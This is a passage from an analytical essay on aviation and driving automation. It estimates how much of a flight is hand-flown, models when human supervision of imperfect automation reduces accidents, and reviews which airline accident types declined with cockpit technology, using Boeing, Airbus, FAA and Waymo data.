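A 2015 New York Times article, reprinted by Business Standard, reported that Boeing 777 pilots said in a survey that they spent seven minutes flying manually in a typical flight. Smith recalls that the article gave a lower figure for Airbus pilots. *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019) gives an average of three to six minutes for larger aircraft.

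Some pilots' reports, however, suggest more than a few minutes of hand-flying per flight. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. If they meant the whole climb to that height and the whole descent from it, they were hand-flying for well over ten minutes per flight. But they may have meant only part of the climb and descent, or only some flights. Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

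Flight recorders log whether the autopilot is engaged, so their data could show how much of a flight it flies. Airlines already analyse such data for other purposes. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes one operator's study of how its pilots used the rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. But only two of the nine US airlines in the audit had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily operations, and the Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. The auditors wanted to know because pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill.

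### Why the percentage depends on the length of the flight

Hand-flying takes place mostly at the two ends of a flight, so it takes roughly the same number of minutes on a short trip as on a long one. The share of the flight that it takes up is:

manual share = manual minutes / total minutes

If the crew fly by hand for ten minutes, the autopilot flies 83% of a one-hour flight and 98% of a ten-hour flight.

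The autopilot's share also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose an airline operates a one-hour flight and a ten-hour flight, and the pilots fly ten minutes of each manually. The average of the two automated shares is 91%, but the autopilot flew 640 of the 660 total minutes, or 97%. An official who says "90 percent of the time" could mean either kind of average.

We can compare the published figures by applying them to a flight of average length. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures worldwide in 2025, or about 142 minutes per flight.

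| Published figure | Who gave it | Manual share of a 142-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Automation in use 90% of the time | Senior FAA officials | 10%, or 14 minutes |
| 7 minutes by hand | Boeing 777 pilots in a survey | 4.9% |
| 3 to 6 minutes by hand | Rice and Winter | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| About 3 minutes by hand | Associated Press, probably from Coffman | 2.1% |
| About 80 seconds by hand | Coffman, for commuter airlines | 0.9% |

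If the estimates in minutes are about right, the autopilot flies 95% to 99% of an average flight, and the FAA officials' figure of 90% is too low. Their figure would fit a 70-minute flight with seven minutes of hand-flying, but on a ten-hour flight it would mean an hour of hand-flying, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory autopilot use in cruise. The 90% is best read as "most of the time".

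### Flying through the autopilot

Many pilots object to these figures because they seem to imply that the crew do nothing for the rest of the flight. In *Two Pilots, One Pilot, No Pilots* (Ask the Pilot, 2023), Smith attacks engineering professor Missy Cummings's remark to CNN that pilots spend only three minutes per flight flying the plane. He accepts that they steer by hand for a fairly short time, though he says it is more than three minutes. But he thinks they fly the aircraft throughout, because they have to tell the automation what to do, and how, when and where to do it.

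Smith illustrates this with a descent in his Boeing 767 from 25,000 to 7,000 feet, with the autopilot on throughout. He dials in 7,000, and the other pilot verifies it. He then starts down the path calculated by the flight management system, at about 315 knots. Aircraft must slow to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The system can slow the aircraft by itself, but this sometimes takes it off the planned path. So at around 11,000 feet he switches to vertical speed mode, cuts the descent to 1,000 feet a minute or less and sets 250 knots, and the thrust levers come back. He adjusts the rate of descent until the aircraft reaches 250 knots near 10,000 feet, perhaps using the spoilers, panels on the wings that add drag. Then he selects another mode to hold that speed for the rest of the descent. He also has course changes to enter during the descent.

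Smith is right that this is skilled work, and a record of hands on the controls would miss all of it. The figures can still be right, because they measure only how long pilots steer by hand. That is useful for judging how much practice pilots get at steering, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to judge whether the aircraft could do without its crew. In that descent, the pilots made several decisions that the autopilot only carried out.

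### Time, risk and difficulty

Fatal accidents are concentrated near the runway, where the autopilot does the least flying. Boeing's summary estimates how much of a 90-minute flight each phase takes and counts the fatal accidents in each phase from 2016 to 2025. The last column of the table below shows how pilots usually use the autopilot in each phase.

| Phase | Share of flight time | Fatal accidents | Who usually moves the controls |
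|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, loading and parked | Not counted | 2 | Pilot, when the aircraft is moving |
| Take-off | 1% | 5 | Pilot |
| Initial climb | 1% | 2 | Pilot, then autopilot |
| Climb | 14% | 3 | Autopilot |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | Autopilot |
| Descent | 11% | 1 | Autopilot |
| Initial approach | 12% | 0 | Usually autopilot |
| Final approach | 3% | 4 | Autopilot, then pilot |
| Landing | 1% | 11 | Pilot |

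Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing together last about five and a half minutes, or 6% of the flight, and account for 22 of the 31 fatal accidents. Cruise takes up more than half of the flight and accounts for three. Fatal accidents were about 200 times as frequent per minute in landing as in cruise, but this ratio is very rough because there were so few accidents and the time shares are heavily rounded. Boeing leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified it. Including it would increase the share of fatal accidents at the start of the flight.

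An autopilot that flies 90% of the time therefore does not handle 90% of the risk. If it had made cruise perfectly safe and changed nothing else, it would have prevented three of these 31 accidents. Car statistics have a similar problem: when drivers use a system mainly on highways, most of its miles are driven where crashes are relatively rare.

Accidents near the runway cannot simply be blamed on hand-flying either. An aircraft there is low and slow, with little room to recover, whether a pilot or the autopilot is flying. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* adds that on approach and landing the crew have to navigate, reconfigure the aircraft and talk to controllers, often in crowded airspace or bad weather. Boeing sorts accidents by phase of flight and does not record whether the autopilot was on. In one of the five take-off accidents, in Louisville in November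 2025, the left engine of a UPS cargo aircraft separated from the wing. The pilots would have been flying by hand at the time, but that does not mean hand-flying caused the accident.

Like risk, the difficulty of automating a flight varies greatly from one phase to another. For much of the cruise, the autopilot has to hold an altitude and follow a line, and the autopilots of the 1930s could already keep an aircraft roughly level and on a heading. Landing takes up only about 1% of a short flight, but automating it requires far more accurate guidance and enough redundancy to survive a fault a few feet above the runway. A system can therefore handle most of the flying time long before it can handle the hardest phases.

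Boeing's table also understates the autopilot's benefit, because it counts accidents in a fleet that already relies on automation and omits any accidents the autopilot prevented. Cruise may look safe partly because the autopilot holds the altitude without tiring. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with similar flights made without the automation, not just the share of accidents in each phase.

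## Why imperfect automation and an imperfect supervisor can be safer together

Automation that makes dangerous errors more often than a person does can still reduce accidents if a supervisor corrects nearly all of those errors in time. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on the people who supervise self-driving test cars, compares these safety drivers to the adults who accompany teenage learners. Nobody expects the test cars or their safety drivers to be perfect. Safety depends on how often both fail at once, which a short formula can express.

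### The supervised accident rate

The formula needs four quantities, all for the same kind of travel:

- m is the accident rate when a person controls the vehicle by hand.
- h is the rate of automation errors that would cause an accident if nobody corrected them.
- c is the catch probability, the chance that the supervisor notices such an error and corrects it in time.
- s is the rate of accidents that the combination itself creates. For example, a driver may misread what the car is doing, grab the wheel and swerve into the next lane.

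The supervisor misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so:

supervised rate = h × (1 − c) + s

Without a supervisor, nobody corrects the automation's errors and the accidents in s disappear, so the unsupervised rate is about h. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) use the same product for test cars with safety drivers, multiplying the automation's failure rate by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with those failures.

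As an invented example, suppose that m is 1, h is 20 and s is 0.1 per million hours, and that the supervisor catches 98% of the errors. The supervised rate is then 20 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.5, half the manual rate. Without a supervisor, the same machine would have 20 accidents per million hours, 20 times the manual rate.

Now suppose engineers cut the dangerous errors from 20 to 4, but the supervisor comes to trust the machine and catches only 85% of them. The supervised rate is 4 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.7. The accident rate has risen by 40% even though the machine makes one-fifth as many dangerous errors, because the share that the supervisor misses has grown 7.5-fold, from 2% to 15%. With a supervisor as watchful as before, the rate would have fallen to 0.18. The improvement reduces accidents only if the supervisor still catches more than 90% of the errors.

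Norman warned of a drop like this when he argued that attention drifts if a system almost never fails. In a hypothetical example from Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a car stops at 999 stop signs in a row, and hardly any driver is ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth.

The formula also gives the catch probability at which supervised automation is exactly as safe as manual control. Supervision beats manual control when:

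h × (1 − c) + s < m

Subtracting s and dividing by h gives 1 − c < (m − s) / h, and therefore:

c > 1 − (m − s) / h

| Invented example, per million hours | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors (h) | 20 | 4 |
| Catch probability (c) | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Break-even catch probability | 0.955 | 0.775 |
| Supervised accident rate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unsupervised accident rate | 20 | 4 |
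| Manual accident rate | 1 | 1 |

The original machine has the lower supervised accident rate but tolerates a much smaller lapse in supervision. If its supervisor's catch probability falls three points, to 95%, the rate rises to 1.1 and manual control is safer. The same drop with the improved machine raises the rate only from 0.7 to 0.82. If h is below m − s, which is 0.9 here, the automation is safer than manual control even if the supervisor catches nothing. If s is as large as m, no supervisor can make the automation safer than manual control.

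### Where the gain comes from

The manual accident rate does not appear in the formula for the supervised rate, because the person's steering errors no longer go straight to the controls. If a driver who is steering by hand looks away for three seconds, the car may drift out of its lane. When automation is steering, the same lapse causes harm only if the automation also makes an error in those three seconds.

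Automation and its human supervisor often make errors for different reasons. Boredom can cause a pilot holding an altitude to make mistakes, but it does not affect an autopilot, and a driver can easily see a concrete barrier that a camera system has failed to recognise. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety. An earlier study had judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they correctly identified less than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a person who spots 80% of hazards, helped by an AI system that spots 70%, would leave only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% undetected. If the person were tired and spotted only half, 15% would go undetected.

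These figures assume that the person's misses and the AI system's are independent. If the system overlooked every hazard that the person overlooked, the pair would miss 20%, no better than the person alone. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, and gives the example of people who defer uncritically to a wrong answer. Similarly, a person who stops looking for hazards because the system has found none will miss any that the system missed.

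Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put the missing term into the calculation. They studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a specialist to examine. If the specialist and the software search each X-ray separately:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(specialist misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the X-rays that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the specialist, and zero if there is no such link. It is negative if the software does best on the X-rays where the specialist does worst, and the pair then miss less than they would if their errors were independent.

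In the formula for supervised driving, the catch probability already includes this effect, because it is the chance that the supervisor corrects the automation given that it has just made an error. This chance can be much lower than the share of time the supervisor is alert. A driver who is alert 98% of the time may still miss many errors if most of the errors happen when low sun blinds both the camera and the driver.

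Automation can also free the supervisor's attention, which may prevent accidents unrelated to steering. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* says that automated flight controls can make a crew more aware of the situation by reducing their workload, but less aware by hiding the signs of a malfunction. Canellas and Haga add that the relief often comes at the wrong time, because workload is very low while everything is normal and jumps when something goes wrong, which is when the person most needs spare attention.

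### When supervisors fail together

A second supervisor can make automation much safer. Suppose each of two pilots would miss 10% of the automation's dangerous errors. With the original machine from the example, the supervised rate with one pilot would be 20 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1, about twice the manual rate. If the pilots' misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the errors, and the rate falls to 20 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.3.

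Two pilots in the same cockpit may both mishear an instruction, or may both be tired at the end of a night flight and looking at the same misleading display. Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that they can defeat the purpose of having a backup. The beta-factor model, the simplest way to represent them, assumes that a fixed fraction of each part's failures comes from a shared cause and that the rest are independent.

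If a fifth of each pilot's misses have a common cause, both miss the same 2% of errors. Each also misses 8% independently, and these misses coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases. In total, both pilots miss about 2.6% of errors, more than two and a half times as many as if all their misses were independent. The supervised rate is then 0.63, still better than manual control but twice as high as in the independent case.

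A third pilot would hardly help. The independent part would shrink to 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%, but the 2% from the shared cause would remain. Removing that cause, for example by giving the pilots separate sources of information, would help far more than adding another pilot with the same weakness.

Analysts of human error use a similar scale for people. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe five levels of dependence between one person's action and the next: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. If a person normally fails 10% of the time, the standard equations put their chance of failing after a colleague has failed at 14.5% for low dependence, 23% for moderate and 55% for high. In the example of the two pilots, the chance is 26%, a little above moderate.

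### Which errors the engineers remove

A machine can become much more reliable without making the supervised vehicle much safer. Strigini and colleagues show this with illustrative figures for the X-ray software. 90% of cancers are easy to find, 10% are difficult, and the specialist using the software misses 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers the overall miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

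This is because the specialist depends on the software much more in difficult cases. On easy cases, the specialist misses 14% when the software marks the right features and 18% when it does not. On difficult cases, the figures are 40% and 90%.

The same thing can happen with a supervised vehicle. Suppose that 19 of the original machine's 20 dangerous errors are slow and obvious, such as a gradual drift out of the lane, and that the supervisor catches 99.9% of them. The twentieth is a sudden swerve, which the supervisor catches only 62% of the time. The supervisor still catches 98% of all the errors, but 95% of those missed are swerves.

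| Invented example, per million hours | Unsupervised rate | Overall catch probability | Supervised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 20 | 98% | 0.50 |
| Engineers remove 16 of the slow errors | 4 | 90% | 0.48 |
| Engineers remove the swerve | 19 | 99.9% | 0.12 |

Removing most of the slow errors makes the machine five times safer on its own but barely changes the accident rate under supervision. Removing the swerve cuts supervised accidents by three quarters, though the machine remains almost as dangerous when nobody is watching. Making supervised driving safer can therefore require different work from making driverless operation safe.

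The example also shows that a supervisor can catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less attentive. In the second row, the catch probability drops from 98% to 90% only because engineers removed the errors that were easy to catch. Anyone who sees drivers catching a smaller share of errors after a software update should check for this effect before blaming complacency.

Koopman makes a related distinction between limitations and misbehaviours. A limitation is a boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably handle, such as a system that never responds to traffic lights. A misbehaviour, such as a sudden swerve or violent braking, may happen too fast for even a professional to correct, and he thinks manufacturers should treat it as a design defect rather than the driver's failure. He says a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops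 at none, because the driver of the second car knows they always have to do the stopping.

### A person guarding a machine, or a machine guarding a person

Automatic emergency braking backs up a human driver rather than relying on a human to back it up, so it doesn't give the driver the new task of watching a machine.

If the guard prevents a share g of the accidents that the person would otherwise have, and its own mistaken interventions cause accidents at a rate f, then:

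guarded rate = m × (1 − g) + f

Suppose the guard prevents 40% of accidents and causes 0.02 per million hours. With the same manual rate of 1, the guarded rate is 0.62. That is somewhat worse than the well-supervised machine's 0.5, but the guard can perform much worse than expected before it does more harm than good. It breaks even when g equals f / m, which here means preventing only 2% of accidents. For the original machine to break even, the person supervising it has to catch 95.5% of its errors.

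The two arrangements also differ in what happens when the backup stops working. If the emergency braking fails without alerting the driver, the rate returns to about 1, the manual rate, unless the driver has come to rely on the braking. If the supervisor of the original machine falls asleep, the rate rises to 20.

A guard has to decide when to act, which is difficult. *CARPAL* (2020) presents a system that predicts where the driver is heading and decides whether to intervene. In its tests, an intervention counts as correct only if the driver's path would come within 1.6 metres of an obstacle and the machine's own plan would be better. The second condition matters because the machine may have misperceived the scene. False alarms can be dangerous on the road, because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway can be hit from behind. Radpour treats a false alarm as mere "operational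 friction", which is reasonable when the alarm is a message on a laboratory screen.

Many cars combine both arrangements, with a driver who watches the steering system and emergency braking that backs them both up. If the braking prevented 40% of the accidents that the driver of the original machine failed to prevent, the supervised rate would fall from 0.5 to 20 × 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.34. But if steering and braking rely on the same camera and it fails to recognise a barrier, the braking will probably miss the barrier too. Airliners also combine the two arrangements, as the crew watch the autopilot while flight envelope protection and terrain warnings guard against the crew's errors.

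### Measuring the quantities

Real values of h and c are hard to obtain because an error that somebody corrects usually causes no accident that can be counted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate them for Waymo's test cars. In 2019 trained operators supervised the cars for 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Each time an operator took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done next and, where necessary, how other road users would have reacted.

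The simulations produced 29 contacts with vehicles or people that the operators had avoided. There were also 18 real contacts, 17 in supervised cars and one in a further 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. If the operators' presence caused none of those 17, the supervised cars would have had 46 contacts without operators, so the operators prevented 63% of them.

That percentage is only a rough guide to the catch probability. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. Operators could seldom have prevented these, so they probably caught a higher share of the preventable ones. Nearly all the contacts also involved an error by another road user, whereas h counts the automation's errors. Waymo expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe injuries, so this data doesn't measure how well operators prevent fatal crashes.

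Schwall and colleagues also found that more than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to any contact if the operator had not intervened. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how many accidents a supervisor prevents.

In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues cite a finding that aircraft malfunctions require the crew to intervene on 20% of flights, and say that crews mostly handle them smoothly. Using that percentage, the pilots' union ALPA calculates in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

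The figure of 157,000 can be reconstructed from the roughly 629,000 successful flights per accident. Crews handle malfunctions on 20% of those flights, or 126,000, and dividing by 0.8, on the assumption that human error plays a part in 80% of accidents, gives 157,000. Crews therefore handle malfunctions routinely, but this doesn't mean they averted 157,000 accidents, because many malfunctions would have done no harm, and most have nothing to do with the autopilot. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a simulator study by NASA and the FAA, reports little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert. For airliners, the formula therefore explains how supervision could work, but nobody yet has the data to apply it.

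### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats the catch probability as one fixed number, but it depends on how much time the supervisor has, how tired the supervisor is and how reliable the automation has seemed. An average can be misleading if the automation errs most when the supervisor is weakest. Suppose the original machine makes 4 errors per million hours in daylight and 36 at night, and the driver catches 99% by day and 97% at night. With equal hours of each, the average error rate is still 20 and the average catch probability is still 98%. But the missed errors come to 0.56 per million hours instead of 0.4, and the supervised rate is 0.66.

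The person and the machine also influence each other. Strigini and colleagues caution that their type of model can predict the effect of small changes, but a large change in the machine may alter how people use it. The supervisor's choices also affect h. Holbrook and colleagues found a flight in which the pilots reset the selected speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Foresight like this prevents an error from developing, so it would never be counted as a catch.

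Finally, people may change where and how they travel. Suppose drivers who had one accident in a million hours of driving by hand buy a system that halves their accident rate on those trips. Because driving is now less tiring, they add 300,000 hours late at night, when their accident rate with the system is 2 per million hours. They now have 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 accidents, 10% more than before, even though their rate per hour has fallen by 15%.

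## Which airline accidents became rarer as automation spread

Three kinds of fatal airline accident have become much rarer since the 1980s: controlled flight into terrain, loss of control in flight, and runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. Automation very probably caused much of the decline in terrain accidents and some of the decline in losses of control. But the best evidence concerns devices that warn pilots or limit what they can make the aircraft do, and researchers know much less about the effect of the autopilot.

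### Four generations of jets

Airbus's analysis of jet accidents, updated in February 2026, covers 1958 to 2025. It counts accidents on commercial flights by jets built to carry more than 40 passengers, including cargo versions. Nearly all of these jets are Western-built. The analysis excludes business jets, sabotage, terrorism and suicide. Airbus sorts the jets into four generations by technology.

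| Generation | In service from | New technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, DC-9, first Boeing 737s | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warning | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s | 0.14 | 2025 |
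| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

Each rate is a ten-year average, and the table gives the last one that Airbus publishes for each generation. Airbus's definition of a fatal accident includes serious injuries, but the company seems to count only accidents that killed someone. Its total for 2025 omits a landing accident in Toronto that, according to Boeing, seriously injured two people.

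Airbus also calculates how far each main type of fatal accident fell from one generation to the next, and proposes a mechanism for each.

| Accident type | Generations compared | Fall in fatal accident rate | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 2 and 3 | 87% | Navigation displays and flight management systems help crews to know where they are, and terrain warning alerts them to high ground |
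| Loss of control in flight | 3 and 4 | 91% | Flight envelope protection resists commands that would, for example, stall the aircraft |
| Runway excursion | 3 and 4 | 60% | New systems help crews to manage the aircraft's energy and warn them if they may not stop in time |

Energy here means height and speed. An aircraft that reaches the runway too high or too fast needs more distance to stop.

None of these explanations involves the autopilot. Airbus presents better autopilots as the main advance of generation 2, but doesn't give a percentage reduction for any accident type between generations 1 and 2.

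### Problems with comparing generations

The rates for the older generations come from more dangerous decades. The generation 1 figure covers roughly the 1970s, and the generation 2 figure covers the ten years to about 2008. Much besides automation changed over that time. Crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and question each other's decisions, became standard in the 1980s. Many airlines later began to analyse flight-recorder data routinely, and the trade publication FlightGlobal reported a measurable difference in safety between Western airlines that had done so for years and those that had not. Engines also became more reliable. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

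The comparison between generations 3 and 4 is fairer because both rates cover the same years, 2016 to 2025. The 91% and 60% falls are less fair comparisons because they use averages over each generation's whole time in service, and generation 4 has done more of its flying in recent, safer years.

Boeing's figures for individual aircraft types show how much safety can improve without fly-by-wire. They count hull losses, meaning accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair.

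| Aircraft | Airbus' generation | Fatal hull losses | Fatal hull losses per million departures | All hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 2 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Airbus A318 to A321, original versions | 4 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The fatal accident rate fell by 70% from the earlier to the later group of generation 3 Boeing 737s, although neither has flight envelope protection. The Airbus A320 family has it, but its rate is almost the same as that of its most direct competitors, the 737-600 to -900. The comparison is a little unfair to Airbus because the A320's record starts in 1988, about ten years earlier. The true rates could also differ moderately in either direction, since the figures are based on only 11 and 14 fatal accidents. Still, they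 suggest that fly-by-wire explains less of the gap between the generations than the headline rates imply.

Accident rates also depend on where aircraft fly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Airport Safety* (1996), a study of 132 accidents on approach, reported an accident rate eight times as high in Latin America as in North America. If airlines in riskier regions fly older aircraft, some of the apparent effect of technology comes from differences in airports, air traffic control and maintenance.

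Two of Airbus' decisions about what to count have little effect on its accident rates. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, although the aircraft entered service in 2017. Generation 3 jets made about 14 million flights in 2025. At that pace over ten years, the two MAX crashes account for about 0.014 of the generation's rate of 0.14 per million flights. Like Boeing, Airbus leaves out the still unclassified Air India crash of June 2025, which involved a Boeing 787 and killed 260 people. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and well over 100 million in the decade, so including the crash would add less than 0.01 to their rate of 0.04.

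A bigger difficulty is that Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025, so comparing generations 3 and 4 largely means comparing other makers' aircraft with Airbus's. Any difference in training, cockpit layout or customers could affect the result, and Airbus has a commercial interest in what the comparison shows.

### Controlled flight into terrain

The evidence is strongest for terrain accidents, because researchers can compare aircraft with and without terrain warning in the same years.

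US airlines have had to carry a ground proximity warning system since 1974. It sounds an alarm if, for example, the aircraft is sinking too fast near the ground or is flying low without being set up to land. The original system senses the ground below the aircraft, so it may give little warning of a steep slope ahead. The newer terrain awareness and warning system uses the aircraft's position and a stored terrain map to check the ground ahead along its path.

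The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) examines 17 crashes of large passenger aircraft into high ground between 1976 and 1981. Eleven of the aircraft had no working warning system, including two whose system the airline had disabled to match other aircraft in the fleet that had none. The Authority judged that a warning, with a correct and timely response, could have prevented nine of these eleven accidents.

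A warning helps only if the crew climbs at once. One crew in the study had 27 seconds' warning. They added power but turned without climbing. The alarm stopped as they crossed a valley, and they hit the ground soon afterwards. Another crew had 13 seconds' warning. They stopped descending but then flew level until a wing clipped the top of a mountain.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents* (1996), 75% of the commercial aircraft that flew into terrain between 1988 and 1994 had no ground proximity warning. Aviation journalist David Learmount reported that the figure covers only the 108 aircraft, out of 156, whose equipment was known. To estimate risk from this figure, we would also need to know what share of all flights lacked the equipment.

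Jets with navigation displays and flight management systems still flew into terrain. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757, a generation 3 jet, hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The FAA then commissioned two studies, which found that the look-ahead terrain warning system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed. The agency required the system on US-registered turbine airplanes with six or more passenger seats by March 2005. FAA official Hop Potter (2006) reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no US-registered airplane with the system had ever flown into terrain.

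Meanwhile, aircraft without the look-ahead system continued to crash into terrain. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported a "complete cessation" of these accidents among aircraft that had it. By the start of 2007, Honeywell, the system's manufacturer, had identified more than 50 incidents in which it may have prevented a crash. A manufacturer's count deserves some caution, but a general improvement in safety cannot easily explain why these crashes stopped only among aircraft with the system.

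Airlines that installed the system early may have been more careful in other ways. In the 1990s the Flight Safety Foundation also ran a campaign to halve terrain accidents within five years. It provided a risk checklist in six languages and training in how to escape from high ground. That campaign probably accounts for some of the improvement.

According to Airbus, the share of flights by jets with both a flight management system and the look-ahead terrain warning rose from 68% to 99% over the last 20 years, so the share lacking one or both fell from 32% to 1%. If only those flights had been at risk, and at a constant rate, the rate of fatal terrain accidents across all flights would have fallen by 97%. It actually fell by 94%. This rough comparison fits the idea that the equipment prevents nearly all such accidents, but it doesn't show how much each system contributed. The US National Business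 Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) names terrain warning as the chief contributor, ahead of better displays.

The benefit is smaller outside the airlines. Mortimer and von Thaden (2000), in *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, asked 26 experienced pilots to read short accounts of 15 terrain crashes at charter and commuter operators and estimate the chance that look-ahead warning would have saved each flight. Their median estimate was 59%. NBAA (2026) credits the technology with a 98% reduction at airlines over two decades, but counts 38 accidents to other turbine aircraft from 2017 to 2025 that killed 114 people. It mainly blames outdated or broken equipment and crews who respond too late.

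There is strong evidence that terrain warning systems prevented airliners from flying into terrain. The mechanism is simple, and these accidents stopped in aircraft with the system but continued in those without it.

### Loss of control in flight

The 91% fall in losses of control comes from averages over different periods, but Airbus also compares the generations over the same ten years. From 2016 to 2025, generation 3 jets had 0.06 fatal losses of control per million flights and generation 4 jets had none. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. At generation 3's rate, we would expect six such accidents in 100 million flights. If accidents happen independently, the probability of having none is e^−6, or about one in 400. Generation 4 jets made considerably more than 100 million flights, so the probability is even lower.

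It is harder to show that flight envelope protection caused the difference. It directly guards against stalls, a common way of losing control. But generation 3 also includes many older aircraft, and nobody appears to have compared the two generations at the same airlines, on the same routes and with similar training.

Figures for loss of control can show that automation prevents pilots' mistakes while missing some of the accidents that automation causes, because of how the category is defined. Airbus excludes losses of control caused mainly by a system failure. Boeing classifies the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, in which automation repeatedly pushed the nose down, as a system failure. If Airbus does the same, it does not count that crash as a loss of control.

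The evidence that flight envelope protection prevents loss-of-control accidents is therefore moderate. It is little evidence of the autopilot's effect, because the protection also works when a pilot is flying by hand. An autopilot can prevent a loss of control by keeping the wings level in cloud, but it can also contribute to one by disconnecting abruptly when the aircraft is out of balance. Airbus' figures cannot show which effect is larger.

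### Runway excursions

The case that automation made accidents rarer is weakest for runway excursions. Airbus attributes much of the improvement to systems that compare height and speed with the runway available and warn the crew if the aircraft may not stop in time. These systems first appeared on Airbus aircraft in 2007, and only 18% of the worldwide fleet had Airbus' version in 2025.

That is too few to explain a 60% fall. Generation 4 jets made 59% of all flights in 2025. If they make up a similar share of the fleet, about 30% of them have the warning. Even if the warning prevented every excursion in those aircraft, it would cut the generation's total by only about 30%, and by less in earlier years, when fewer aircraft had it. Other improvements, such as better brakes, longer runways or stricter rules about abandoning a poor approach, may account for the rest.

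Runway excursions also remain common. In Boeing's summary of the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, six are in a category that combines runway excursions with hard landings and touchdowns short of the runway. Six were losses of control, and only one was a controlled flight into terrain.

### Electronic cockpits in light aircraft

Airlines improved their equipment, training and procedures together, so their safety record cannot show whether better equipment alone would have been enough. Light aircraft provide a better test, because manufacturers began selling the same models with electronic displays instead of conventional dials in the early 2000s, and many private pilots received no training specific to the new displays.

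The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes a study that compared electronic and conventional cockpits in single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that 5,516 of the aircraft had electronic cockpits and 2,848 had conventional ones. Together they had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, of which 62 were fatal.

| | Electronic cockpit | Conventional cockpit |
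|---|---|---|
| Accidents, 2002 to 2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002 to 2008 | 39 (31%) | 23 (16%) |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006 and 2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006 and 2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

Flight instructor Max Trescott, in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, reports that aircraft with electronic cockpits and conventional aircraft had about the same number of accidents per hour flown, but fatal accidents were more than twice as common in those with electronic cockpits. Collisions with terrain made up 16% of accidents in aircraft with electronic cockpits and 8% in conventional aircraft.

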